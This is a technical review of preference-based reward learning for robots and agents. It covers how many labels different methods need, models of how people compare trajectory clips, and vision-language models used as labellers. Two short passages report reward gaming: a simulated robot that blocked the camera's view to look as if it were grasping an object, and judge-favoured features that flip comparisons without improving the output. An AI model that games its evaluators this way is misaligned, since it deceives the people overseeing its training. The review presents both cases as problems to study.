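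PrefO2O uses no human answers about the new task. For each earlier comparison, it first learns a compact description of how the preferred trajectory differs from the rejected one. On the new task, it matches pairs of trajectories to earlier pairs that play a similar role and copies the answers given for those pairs, giving less weight to doubtful matches. The agent also starts with the reward model from the earlier tasks and keeps adjusting it. This is offline-to-online transfer, because the program first learns from stored comparisons and then keeps learning while the agent acts.

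Graduate students and staff gave 100 answers for each earlier task. Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O matched or beat a version of preference learning trained from scratch on the new task, where a program supplied the answers. PrefO2O's performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when it was moved to a different robot. The table converts the label counts into time at four seconds an answer.

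| Method and task | Answers | Who answered | Time at four seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method, backflip | 900 | Researchers | 60 minutes |
| PEBBLE, backflip | 50 | Researchers | 3 minutes |
| PEBBLE, opening a window | 2,500 | Program | 167 minutes |
| SURF, opening a window | 400 | Program | 27 minutes |
| PrefO2O, new task for a robot arm | 300 on three earlier tasks, none on the new one | Students and staff | 20 minutes |

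These savings should mostly hold per minute of the person's time, because the person still compares two short clips and the computer does the extra work. Pretraining may even make the clips easier to judge. The evidence is best for PEBBLE, which people used to teach real goals in under an hour. The saving from SURF depends on how well pseudo-labeling works when people make mistakes. Transfer works only for preferences that the tasks share, such as efficient and steady movement, so comparisons between walking robots can't show that the next user wants a backflip.

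### Comparing several clips at once

A person can also give more labels per minute by judging many items together. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) displayed 2,000 robot states as points on a map, with similar states close together. The user draws loops around groups of points and ranks the groups. The program treats every state in a higher group as better than every state in a lower one, so ranking one group of 20 above another group of 20 yields 400 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, and some will be wrong because the groups mix better and worse states.

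Unusually, Zhang and colleagues measured how much human time their method needed. For an arm that reaches to a point, it matched pairwise comparison's best result in 1,330 seconds instead of 3,345, about 2.5 times as fast. For a robot that learns to stand on its head, it did so in 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489, about 7 times as fast. Simulated users gave most of the answers, and their speed was based on timings of a real person.

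The pairwise times assume three seconds per comparison, the figure from the 2017 work on video clips. Here the users would have compared still images, which may take less time. At one second per comparison, the pairwise method would need 1,115 seconds for the arm and be slightly faster than the competing method, whose advantage on the other robot would shrink to 2.3 times. Still images also wouldn't work for judging a backflip, because the person has to see the movement.

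*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to video clips. Its interface arranges the clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour on the same branch. The user picks two branches, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. Lines on the chart show earlier comparisons and suggested pairs on which the reward models disagree.

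If the groups contain eight and five clips, the program makes eight pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. The researchers first tried all 40 possible pairs, but robots trained that way often got stuck with poor behaviour. The user still ends by choosing between two options. Much of the extra information comes from the sorting, because someone who puts eight clips in one group has also judged that they belong together.

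Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each, teaching the one-legged robot to move forward. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The trained robots earned an average reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs. The reward was higher with groups in seven of the ten sessions, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Participants considered groups more efficient and pairs easier to use, and some found the group interface more mentally demanding.

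Kompatscher and colleagues report the larger gain, a 69.34% higher final return, with simulated users. The simulated user that explored the chart could see the clips' true returns and spread its comparisons evenly from bad behaviour to good. A real person would have to judge this range by eye. When every method received the same number of preferences, groups chosen without exploration did significantly worse than pairs, and groups chosen by the exploring user did only slightly better. Grouping therefore helps mainly by producing more labels in the same time, and each label may be less informative.

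In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a household robot to trade off goals such as speed and safety according to a list of weights. They used people's comparisons between groups of trajectories only for finding the right weights. All trajectories in a group come from the same weights, so a careful group and a fast group differ more visibly than two single trajectories might. They report that comparing groups was 17.8% more effective than comparing pairs in human evaluation.

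The 17.8% improvement doesn't show a gain per minute, because with five trajectories in each group, a person has ten recordings to watch instead of two. An improvement of that size would hardly justify five times the viewing, though it might if people can take in a whole group at a glance. The robot also had at most five weights to learn, so the result may not carry over to a reward model with thousands of adjustable parameters.

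### Putting a price on each question

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that chooses between asking for demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and good-or-bad ratings by weighing what it would learn against the trouble it would cause. For each kind of feedback, the robot finds the question with the highest expected information gain. It then divides that gain by the logarithm of a score for the trouble the question would cause, and asks the question with the highest result.

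When all types of feedback were treated as equally demanding, the robot asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons in three of the four simulated tasks. In the other task, where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections and then switched to comparisons. The order agrees with a proof by Bıyık and colleagues that, under their model of human choice, asking for demonstrations first and then choosing comparisons by information gain teaches at least as much as the reverse order.

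Fitzgerald and colleagues then assigned a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a rating. The robot now asked for more ratings, and in one task it asked for them from the start. Accounting for cost therefore weakened the case for comparisons. The robot also learned better on average from a mixture of questions than from any single kind, including comparisons.

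The logarithm shrinks these differences in cost considerably. A demonstration is assigned twice the cost of a comparison, but it only has to provide 30% more information for the robot to choose it. Dividing by the cost itself would require 100% more and would favour the low-cost questions further. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes another rule, which subtracts a multiple of the cost from the information gain, so someone has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit is worth.

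In the INQUIRE experiments, a program answered every question in place of a person. It always gave the best available answer, even for demonstrations, which real people often perform badly. The amounts of effort assigned to each type of question were also only examples, although one is close to a measured value. Fitzgerald's team assumed that a good-or-bad rating takes 50% as much effort as a comparison, and White's participants spent 62% as long on a rating (about 4.3 seconds) as on a comparison (6.9 seconds). Times could be very different for other people, since the adults with paralysis who taught a kitchen robot needed about 44 seconds for each comparison.

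## Whether people compare in the way the algorithms assume

A quick answer saves time only if the algorithm interprets it correctly. Most algorithms assume that, apart from random mistakes, people choose the clip with the higher partial return. If they choose for another reason, even a careful labeller's answers can lead the algorithm to learn the wrong reward, and collecting more answers won't correct it.

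Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible. Theorists also use "regret" for an agent's losses over a whole training run, but here it covers a single clip.

### Two readings of the same choice

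Both models turn a difference between two clips into a probability with the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. If R is a clip's partial return, the usual probability of choosing clip A is

P(A over B) = logistic( R(A) − R(B) )

Lower regret is better, so the regret model reverses the order:

P(A over B) = logistic( regret(B) − regret(A) )

The regret of a clip adds up what each action in it cost:

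regret(A) = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here V*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent behaves as well as possible from then on. Q*(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and then behaves as well as possible. The best action costs nothing. If chance plays no part in the task, the values in the middle of the clip cancel out and leave

regret(A) = V*(start) − ( R(A) + V*(end) )

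Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, and two clips each show it starting five steps away. In clip A the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away.

| | Clip A, towards the goal | Clip B, away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the start | −5 | −5 |
| Value of the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

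The partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between the clips, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose clip A. The partial-return model has the same problem in any task whose reward stays constant until the end. In chess, for example, two clips from the middle of a game always have equal partial returns.

Partial return can also favour the worse clip. In another example from Knox's team, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward, so the first has the higher partial return.

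Cutting trajectories into clips causes much of this disagreement. Both formulas give the same probability for two trajectories that start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance, such as two complete backflip attempts from a standing start. Their probabilities differ for clips of a second or two taken from different moments.

The models also treat luck differently. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble averages 0.5, so it is the better action, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. Someone who compares partial returns without error gives the same answers for both prizes, so nobody can tell from those answers whether to gamble. Someone who compares regret prefers the gamble to the safe action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and prefers the safe action when the prize is 9,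 even to a clip where the gamble wins. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret comparisons always identify the best policies, even if the person never errs.

But this person has to prefer a clip that ends with a loss of 10 to one that loses nothing, and people probably would not do so without instruction. Knox's team suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the interface.

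### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It lost 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road surface, gained 1 for a coin and lost 1 for a roadblock. The instructions expressed the points as money, and the workers drove the van before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

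They gave both models the true rewards and measured each one's cross-entropy loss in predicting the answers. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69. The partial return model reduced this to 0.62 and the regret model to 0.57, an improvement about 70% larger. Neither model predicted individual answers very well, partly because every "same" answer adds a loss of at least 0.69.

A more direct test held the difference in partial return constant. People still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more, so they were apparently considering what would happen after the clip ended, even though nobody had asked them to. This weakens the argument that comparing is easy because it needs no foresight.

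The researchers then fitted rewards to the answers and trained policies on those rewards. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly the best possible score, though the regret model was almost always slightly ahead. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model reached that level more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the partial-return model's performance, and without that batch its policy did worse than moving at random.

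The game was small, and its reward had only six known features. The regret model is harder to use on larger tasks, because V* and Q* depend on the reward that the program is still learning. In principle, the program would have to solve the task again every time it adjusted its estimate of the reward. Knox's team avoided this by estimating the values from a set of policies prepared in advance, but choosing such a set for a complex robot may be difficult.

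Calculating partial return only requires adding up rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) think the rival model describes people better, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* they say that partial return remains appealing because it is simpler and because so much research builds on it. The second reason is an example of path dependence.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

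If people judge by regret, it is surprising that partial-return algorithms have trained so many robots successfully. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. It relies on the optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages. Both models therefore add up one number per step and compare the totals. A program that fits such numbers to regret-based answers will learn the optimal advantage, even if its designer calls the result a reward.

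In the earlier example, the true reward is −1 for every step. The optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can't do better than a total of 0, and it gets 0 only by always taking the best action. It therefore learns the same policy as it would from the true reward. It may also learn faster, because each mistake brings an immediate penalty. The labeller has in effect done part of the credit assignment by looking ahead. In 100 simulated grid tasks, agents needed less practice with the learned advantages than with the true rewards.

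The trouble comes from errors in the fit, especially in the constant that comparisons of equally long clips can't determine. Suppose the program learns values that are all too high by 1.5, so that a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. The agent can step back and forth, gain 1 point each time it returns to the same place, and never finish. In the 2023 paper, using the learned numbers as rewards and using them directly as advantages led to different performance in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether such a loop had a positive total and whether the best policy was supposed to finish.

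Designers can reduce this risk by adding zero-reward steps to the end of finished episodes and including those steps in the clips. In the experiments, this brought the value of the best action closer to zero, but not to zero.

A change in the environment could also cause harm. If someone puts a wall between the robot and the goal, the best route may begin with a step away from the goal. The true reward still works because it subtracts 1 point for a step in any direction, but the old advantages penalise the detour.

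### Training a policy without a reward model

If the program is learning advantages anyway, it could simply choose the action with the highest advantage in each state and skip reinforcement learning. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go further and train the policy directly. They use a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In this version, the best policy π* and the optimal advantage determine each other:

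A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

Here π*(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. Substituting this into the regret model removes the advantage. Without discounting, the result is

P(A over B) = logistic( α Σ log π(a | s) over A − α Σ log π(a | s) over B )

Suppose α is 1, each clip has two steps, and the current policy gives each action in clip A a probability of 0.5 and each action in clip B a probability of 0.25. The log probabilities sum to −1.39 for A and −2.77 for B, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 80%. If the person chooses A, training makes the actions in A a little more likely relative to those in B.

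This also solves the problem of the unknown constant, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so the program can't raise them all together. Hejna and colleagues proved that the method finds the best policy if people follow the regret model and give unlimited answers. With few answers, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has seen. The researchers therefore gave the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

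Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks against an algorithm that fits a reward model and then does offline reinforcement learning. With one comparison for every two clips, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks when the policy received numerical states. With camera images, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks. Contrastive preference learning took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 16.5 for the other algorithm, and used fewer than a quarter as many parameters.

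A program computed the labels for these tests from estimated regret, so they followed the new method's assumption. A smaller test used 100 or 500 human labels per dataset, with an extra model that predicted labels for more pairs. Contrastive preference learning scored 109 against 89 on one hopping-robot dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking-robot dataset. The researchers suspect that the walking labels don't follow regret, because a single person assigned them using rules planned in advance. If so, a method that fits the regret model closely may do badly when labellers use other criteria.

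*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning for the same two reasons: partial return poorly describes how people compare trajectories, and the reinforcement learning stage is hard to compute.

### History and decisive moments

Partial return and regret both give every step in a clip equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, doubt that people do this, because psychologists have found that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. They also doubt the Markov assumption, since a viewer may judge a late event by what came before it.

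Their reward model uses a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences. It gives each step a reward r̂ₜ that depends on everything in the clip up to that step, and a weight wₜ that depends on the whole clip. The program compares the weighted sums:

P(A over B) = logistic( Σ wₜ r̂ₜ over A − Σ wₜ r̂ₜ over B )

For example, a steady walk might have step rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1, while a faster walk that ends in a stumble has 2, 2, 2 and −1. The plain totals are 4 and 5, which favours the faster walk. If the last step of the faster walk has a weight of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, its weighted sum is −0.1. The steady walk has a weighted sum of 1 with any weights that add up to 1, so the weighted sums favour the steady walk.

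Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves, taking ten minutes or less for most datasets. In mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, agents trained with the transformer averaged 49 points, compared with 20 for the standard reward model and 59 for the true reward. The weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back. With 300 answers, a one-legged robot trained with the transformer also learned to do two backflips in a single jump, which it failed to learn with the standard model. This task needs some memory, because the robot looks much the same in its first rotation as in its second.

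The transformer also did well when a program labelled the clips by adding up rewards with equal weight, so its advantage can't come only from matching how people judge. Kim's team think using the history also produces rewards that are easier to learn from. The maze results are also compatible with people judging by regret. When neither clip reaches the goal, the partial returns are equal, but a person can see which robot is heading the right way.

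### What the viewer believes and cannot see

The regret model assumes that people know what the best possible behaviour would achieve. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) drops this assumption. It proposes that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip and the rewards the viewer expects afterwards, whether or not those expectations are correct.

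Suppose a backflip clip ends with the robot upside down in mid-air. Two viewers agree that a clean landing is worth 3 and a crash −3. One gives the robot an 80% chance of landing cleanly, for an expected value of 1.8, while the other gives it a 20% chance, for an expected value of −1.8. They could choose differently even though they want the same thing. Likewise, the FARPLS participant who changed his mind about collisions may have changed his belief about what the robot could still do rather than his goal.

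An algorithm that ignores beliefs would treat such a change as inconsistency. The paper shows that if a person's choices follow bootstrapped return, an agent can still infer the person's goals, whatever the person believes. It also suggests that bootstrapped return could describe how people rate single clips. Switching to ratings therefore probably wouldn't prevent an algorithm from misreading people's foresight.

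Viewers may also miss what the camera doesn't show. OpenAI's 2017 announcement describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The viewers' answers were reasonable given what they saw, and more answers from the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick. Adding a second angle or displaying contact forces would help more than a better formula. But this gives people more to look at, and the extra charts and markers in FARPLS slowed its users down.

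### Labellers who differ in skill and taste

Most programs pool the answers from all labellers and treat disagreement as random error. Suppose 60% of people want a robot to walk quickly and 40% want it to walk gently, and each person is certain of their preference. The Bradley-Terry model represents this split as a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, as though everyone slightly preferred speed. The agent then learns to walk quickly, which is not what the other 40% wanted.

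Disagreement can also come from a lack of skill, in which case it makes sense to filter the answers. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, hired about 100 crowdworkers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. To check their method, they had experts label 300 clips of cars turning left across traffic. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts rose after they saw five worked examples, and rose again, to 98%, when the researchers discarded work that failed a check against expert answers.

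This is a good result if the experts know what counts as a safe turn. But the filter can't distinguish a careless worker from one who has different preferences, and the 98% measures only how well the remaining labels match the researchers' standard.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, try to preserve differences in taste between users. They consider devices such as powered exoskeletons, where each person gives few answers and regulators require extensive checks of the software. Training and validating a separate policy for every user would be too costly, so their method, PREC, learns a small number of policies for groups of similar users.

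1. A network learns to predict how the robot's state will change, using everyone's recordings and no labels. This gives all the reward models a common description of the robot's behaviour.
2. The designer chooses the number of groups, and each group gets its own reward model.
3. The program assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains their answers.
4. It retrains each group's reward model on its members' answers, while also giving a small weight to everyone else's so that a tiny group doesn't overfit. It then repeats the third and fourth steps.
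5. It trains one policy for each group.

For example, if one model assigns a user's three answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 (a product of 0.50) and another assigns them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 (a product of 0.12), the user joins the first model's group. In simulated walking and running tasks with few and noisy answers, PREC's policies served users better overall than one shared policy. They also served users better than separate policies for each user, because each separate policy had so little data.

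PREC learns from single clips labeled good or bad, so differences in taste matter for ratings as well as comparisons. The designer also has to choose the number of groups, and someone whose taste matches none of them still gets a policy made for other people.

### Do simulated results carry over to people?

Simulated labellers in benchmarks such as B-Pref mostly choose by partial return, which is the assumption in dispute. Kim and colleagues found that their own answers often differed from those of a simulated labeller, and that standard reward models did worse with the human answers on some easy tasks. They warned that tests with simulated labellers could be misleading.

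Yuan and colleagues ran a much larger study, in which they trained agents on stored recordings using hand-written rewards, a program's comparisons or the crowd's comparisons. In the table, the first three rows show averages for one offline algorithm with a standard reward model, the driving results are success rates, and the Atari results are game scores.

| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Program's answers | Crowd's answers |
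|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping robots | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Mazes for a four-legged robot | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| Breakout (Atari) | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Qbert (Atari) | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

The near-tie in the first row means little, because Shin and colleagues found that agents could do almost as well on many such recordings with a constant reward. Driving and the two Atari games are more informative, and people did better than the program on all three. In Breakout, a program that adds up points has to record a tie whenever nobody scores, but a person can see that the paddle is about to miss the ball. Each result averages only three runs, but simulated answers evidently don't always overstate what people can teach.

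A bigger concern is whether simulations or small human studies identify the best algorithm. Yuan's team also tested a transformer modelled on Kim's, using the same offline algorithm and some of the same recordings. The next table compares the results with those from the original labels.

| Recordings | Who labelled | True reward | Standard model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes, medium and large | Kim's team | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
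| Four mazes, medium and large | Crowd | 52.9 | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Hopping robot, mixed skill | Kim's team | 83.1 | 11.6 | 84.5 |
| Hopping robot, mixed skill | Crowd | 97.4 | 87.1 | 22.7 |

With the crowd's labels, the transformer's lead disappeared in the mazes and reversed for the hopping robot. But the two teams also used different software and may have used different numbers of answers. With two other offline algorithms, Yuan's transformer did better than the standard model on average. Still, a result this unstable gives little support to any claim about how people weigh the moments in a clip. The support for regret is firmer, because Knox's team directly tested how well regret predicts human answers, as well as testing the policies.

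### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to compare trajectories in the way a formula assumes, rather than look for a formula that already fits. They used the delivery game again, so they knew the true rewards and could check whether people's answers moved towards partial return or regret.

In the first experiment, the interface showed each clip's partial return or regret, with about 40 people in each group. The designer can show these values only if the reward is already known, so this experiment tested whether people's answers can change at all. In the second, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. A variant taught people in the delivery game and then had them compare clips of a spaceship in a new game with different rewards. The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people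 per group. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to encourage partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the one meant to encourage regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| What the researchers did | Target | Answers moved towards the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
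| Displayed the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the calculation | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Taught the calculation | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it, then changed the game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it, then changed the game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

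Only one reward was worse, and it came from people who had learned to follow partial return. The researchers attribute this to the fact that answers based on partial return can't identify some rewards. In the new game, training people to use regret had no clear effect on how they chose, probably because the calculation tired them. They reported more trouble concentrating than the people who had learned partial return.

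Untrained people in the new game followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return. This supports the 2022 finding with a different game and different people, though each group had only ten people. It also suggests that training people to follow partial return works against how they naturally judge.

The question was harder to word when the game involved chance. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the van ended up, including the effect of luck. But the answers moved significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision and ignores luck.

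Training labellers also takes up some of the time that comparisons save. Someone who has to calculate a number for each clip could report the number, which contains more information than a choice. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying even if the effect is small. The researchers also suggest collecting separate sets of answers that follow different models. Partial-return answers can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret answers can show that buying the ticket was a mistake. If labellers spend most of their time watching the clips, asking both questions about the same pair might add little time.

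## Whether comparisons keep their lead with machine labellers, language models and real robots

If comparisons lead mainly because people find them easy, their lead should shrink when a program does the labelling, because a program doesn't get tired or bored, and when a person stands next to the robot and can act on it directly. If comparisons lead because of the mathematics, their lead should last in both situations. It should also last, at least for a while, if they lead out of habit, so habit is harder to distinguish from the mathematics.

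### A program that compares pictures

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human labeller with a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text and produces text. The designer writes only a short description of the goal, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole".

1. The robot acts, and the program stores camera images of the scene.
2. The program draws two images at random and asks the vision-language model to describe how well each one achieves the goal.
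3. It gives this description back to the model and asks for a label: first image better, second image better, or no discernible difference. It drops pairs with the third label.
4. It fits a reward model to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the robot trains on that reward using PEBBLE.

Each "segment" here is a single image, so these are comparisons of states rather than trajectories. One image is enough to judge whether a drawer is open, but not to judge a backflip.

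The researchers also had the vision-language model score each image from 0 to 1 and fitted a reward model to the scores. Comparing worked better than scoring on all seven tasks, which ranged from balancing a pole to folding a cloth. On six of them, the model's comparisons matched or beat comparisons computed from the true reward. They did better on the cube task, possibly because the true reward, which was written by hand, also gave the robot credit for grasping the cube, which the task didn't require.

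Drifting standards don't explain this result. The vision-language model judged each image separately, so a run of bad attempts couldn't raise its later scores, yet its scores were still worse than its comparisons. The drawer task suggests a different cause. Most of the scores were probably 0, and a reward model can fit such data well by predicting 0 everywhere. When Wang and colleagues ran the reward model trained on these scores on an expert's successful attempt, its output stayed at 0 throughout. Comparisons can still rank two nearly closed drawers, so they gave the reward model something to learn.

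The accuracy of machine comparisons depends on the model and on the images being compared. In RL-VLM-F, labels were more accurate when the images differed more in progress, as one would expect from people. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on up to ten tasks with 100 pairs each. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 82% accuracy, while Gemma 3 12B averaged 51%, hardly better than guessing.

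The same paper describes a task where scoring states can't work. In RingWorld, an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Each position is better than the one behind it, so the preferences are circular and no score can keep rising all the way round. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compare the current image with an earlier one. It gives the agent 1 point for progress, −1 for going backwards and 0 if it isn't confident. Swapping the order of the images must not change which one it rates as better. The agent learned the task with this relative reward but failed when each state had its own score.

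In four Minecraft tasks, the researchers combined the two rewards, training both on the same machine comparisons. The combination succeeded at milking a cow 95% of the time, compared with 50% for RL-VLM-F, and at hunting a cow 52% of the time, compared with 29%. These are averages of three runs, and the RL-VLM-F results varied widely.

### Ratings after some repairs

A year after RL-VLM-F, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. They had a vision-language model grade one image or segment at a time, with labels such as "bad", "average" and "good". They point out that a comparison makes the model process twice as many images, and that a model shown two equally bad attempts often reports a difference that isn't there.

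Ratings did badly at first because of a problem similar to the drawer problem. Early in training nearly every attempt is bad, so a batch of training data may contain only one grade, and the reward model learns to predict that grade for everything. The researchers made sure every batch contained all the grades, and gave rare grades more weight.

They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error, which limits the damage from a wrong label, and this change helped most. If the reward model gives the labelled grade a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The absolute error, summed over the grades, is 1.98 and cannot exceed 2.

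With these repairs, ratings beat every other method on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks, and roughly tied with RL-VLM-F on opening a drawer. The rating method and RL-VLM-F made the same number of queries. The gap between them was widest on household tasks, where RL-VLM-F had only about 75 comparisons per task and learned almost nothing. However, the researchers had improved only the rating method, and each result averages three runs. Two grades worked best for sweeping an object into a hole and three for opening the drawer, while four gave worse results on both tasks.

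So RL-VLM-F beat scoring partly because of how the paper fitted the scores. Machine ratings may still be less accurate than machine comparisons. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected both from the same model for the same robot videos, and the comparisons agreed better with human experts. But they measured agreement by rank correlation, which may have put the ratings at a disadvantage because a five-point scale produces many ties.

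In 20.15% of the training pairs, the video that won the comparison had the lower score. The researchers trusted the comparisons and edited the scores to fit. For example, suppose four videos, ordered from worst to best by comparison, have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are in the wrong order, so the program replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. The scores become 1, 3, 3 and 5. This method always removes every reversal, but it makes the scores more accurate only if the comparisons were right.

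### Pairs when the labeller doesn't tire

People can struggle to rank many clips because they have to remember them all. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, argue that this reason for using pairs doesn't apply to machines, since a vision-language model can rank several images in one query and do so thousands of times. They observe that researchers who use machine labels have still kept the pairwise convention from work with people, which is unusually direct evidence of habit.

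The rankings were fitted with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining item. If three images have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the first from all three is 0.665, and the probability of then choosing the second over the third is 0.731. The probability of the whole ranking is the product, 0.486. With only two images, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

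The table shows a simulated robot arm's success rate after training, averaged over five runs. Every method received four pairs or rankings per round.

| Feedback | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one query each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, as in RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |

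Rankings did not easily beat pairs, even though a ranking of five implies ten pairs. The best ranking size did better than pairs on two tasks and worse on the third, but the best size varied by task, and the standard errors on the last two tasks ranged from about 6 to 20 points. Katkuri and colleagues call rankings competitive, which seems fair. Researchers may have kept using pairs here out of habit, but that doesn't seem to have hurt results much.

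Machine labellers also have trouble with a single overall verdict. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare recordings of a four-legged robot separately for speed, stability and smoothness, much as human annotators do when they give freeform preferences. The model received the robot's states as numbers. On four kinds of simulated terrain, the learned rewards trained robots about as well as an expert's hand-written reward, or better. But the researchers still had to set the weights of the three qualities by hand, and they gave smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles.

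### The first option wins

Comparisons also have a weakness that single ratings avoid, because a machine's choice can depend on which option comes first. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on judging the look of generated videos, tested an existing general-purpose judge by swapping the two videos. The swap reversed the judge's preference in 29.89% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.44% on another. The effect can be larger with text. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one judge's accuracy was 75.8% or 29.6% depending on the order of the replies.

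Showing the options in random order turns position bias into noise. If position alone decides 30% of the pairs, about half of those labels will be wrong, or about 15% of all labels. In B-Pref, a 10% error rate was enough to harm training. Asking about each pair twice, with the order swapped, exposes the bias but doubles the number of queries.

Close pairs are the most vulnerable, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). A program that selects uncertain pairs may therefore collect the judge's least reliable labels.

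Machine labellers' comparisons are also easier to manipulate than their absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that a language-model judge favoured but that didn't improve the text. This reversed about 35% of the judge's comparisons but changed only 9% of its absolute scores. Training an agent against such a judge's comparisons can reward it for producing those features.

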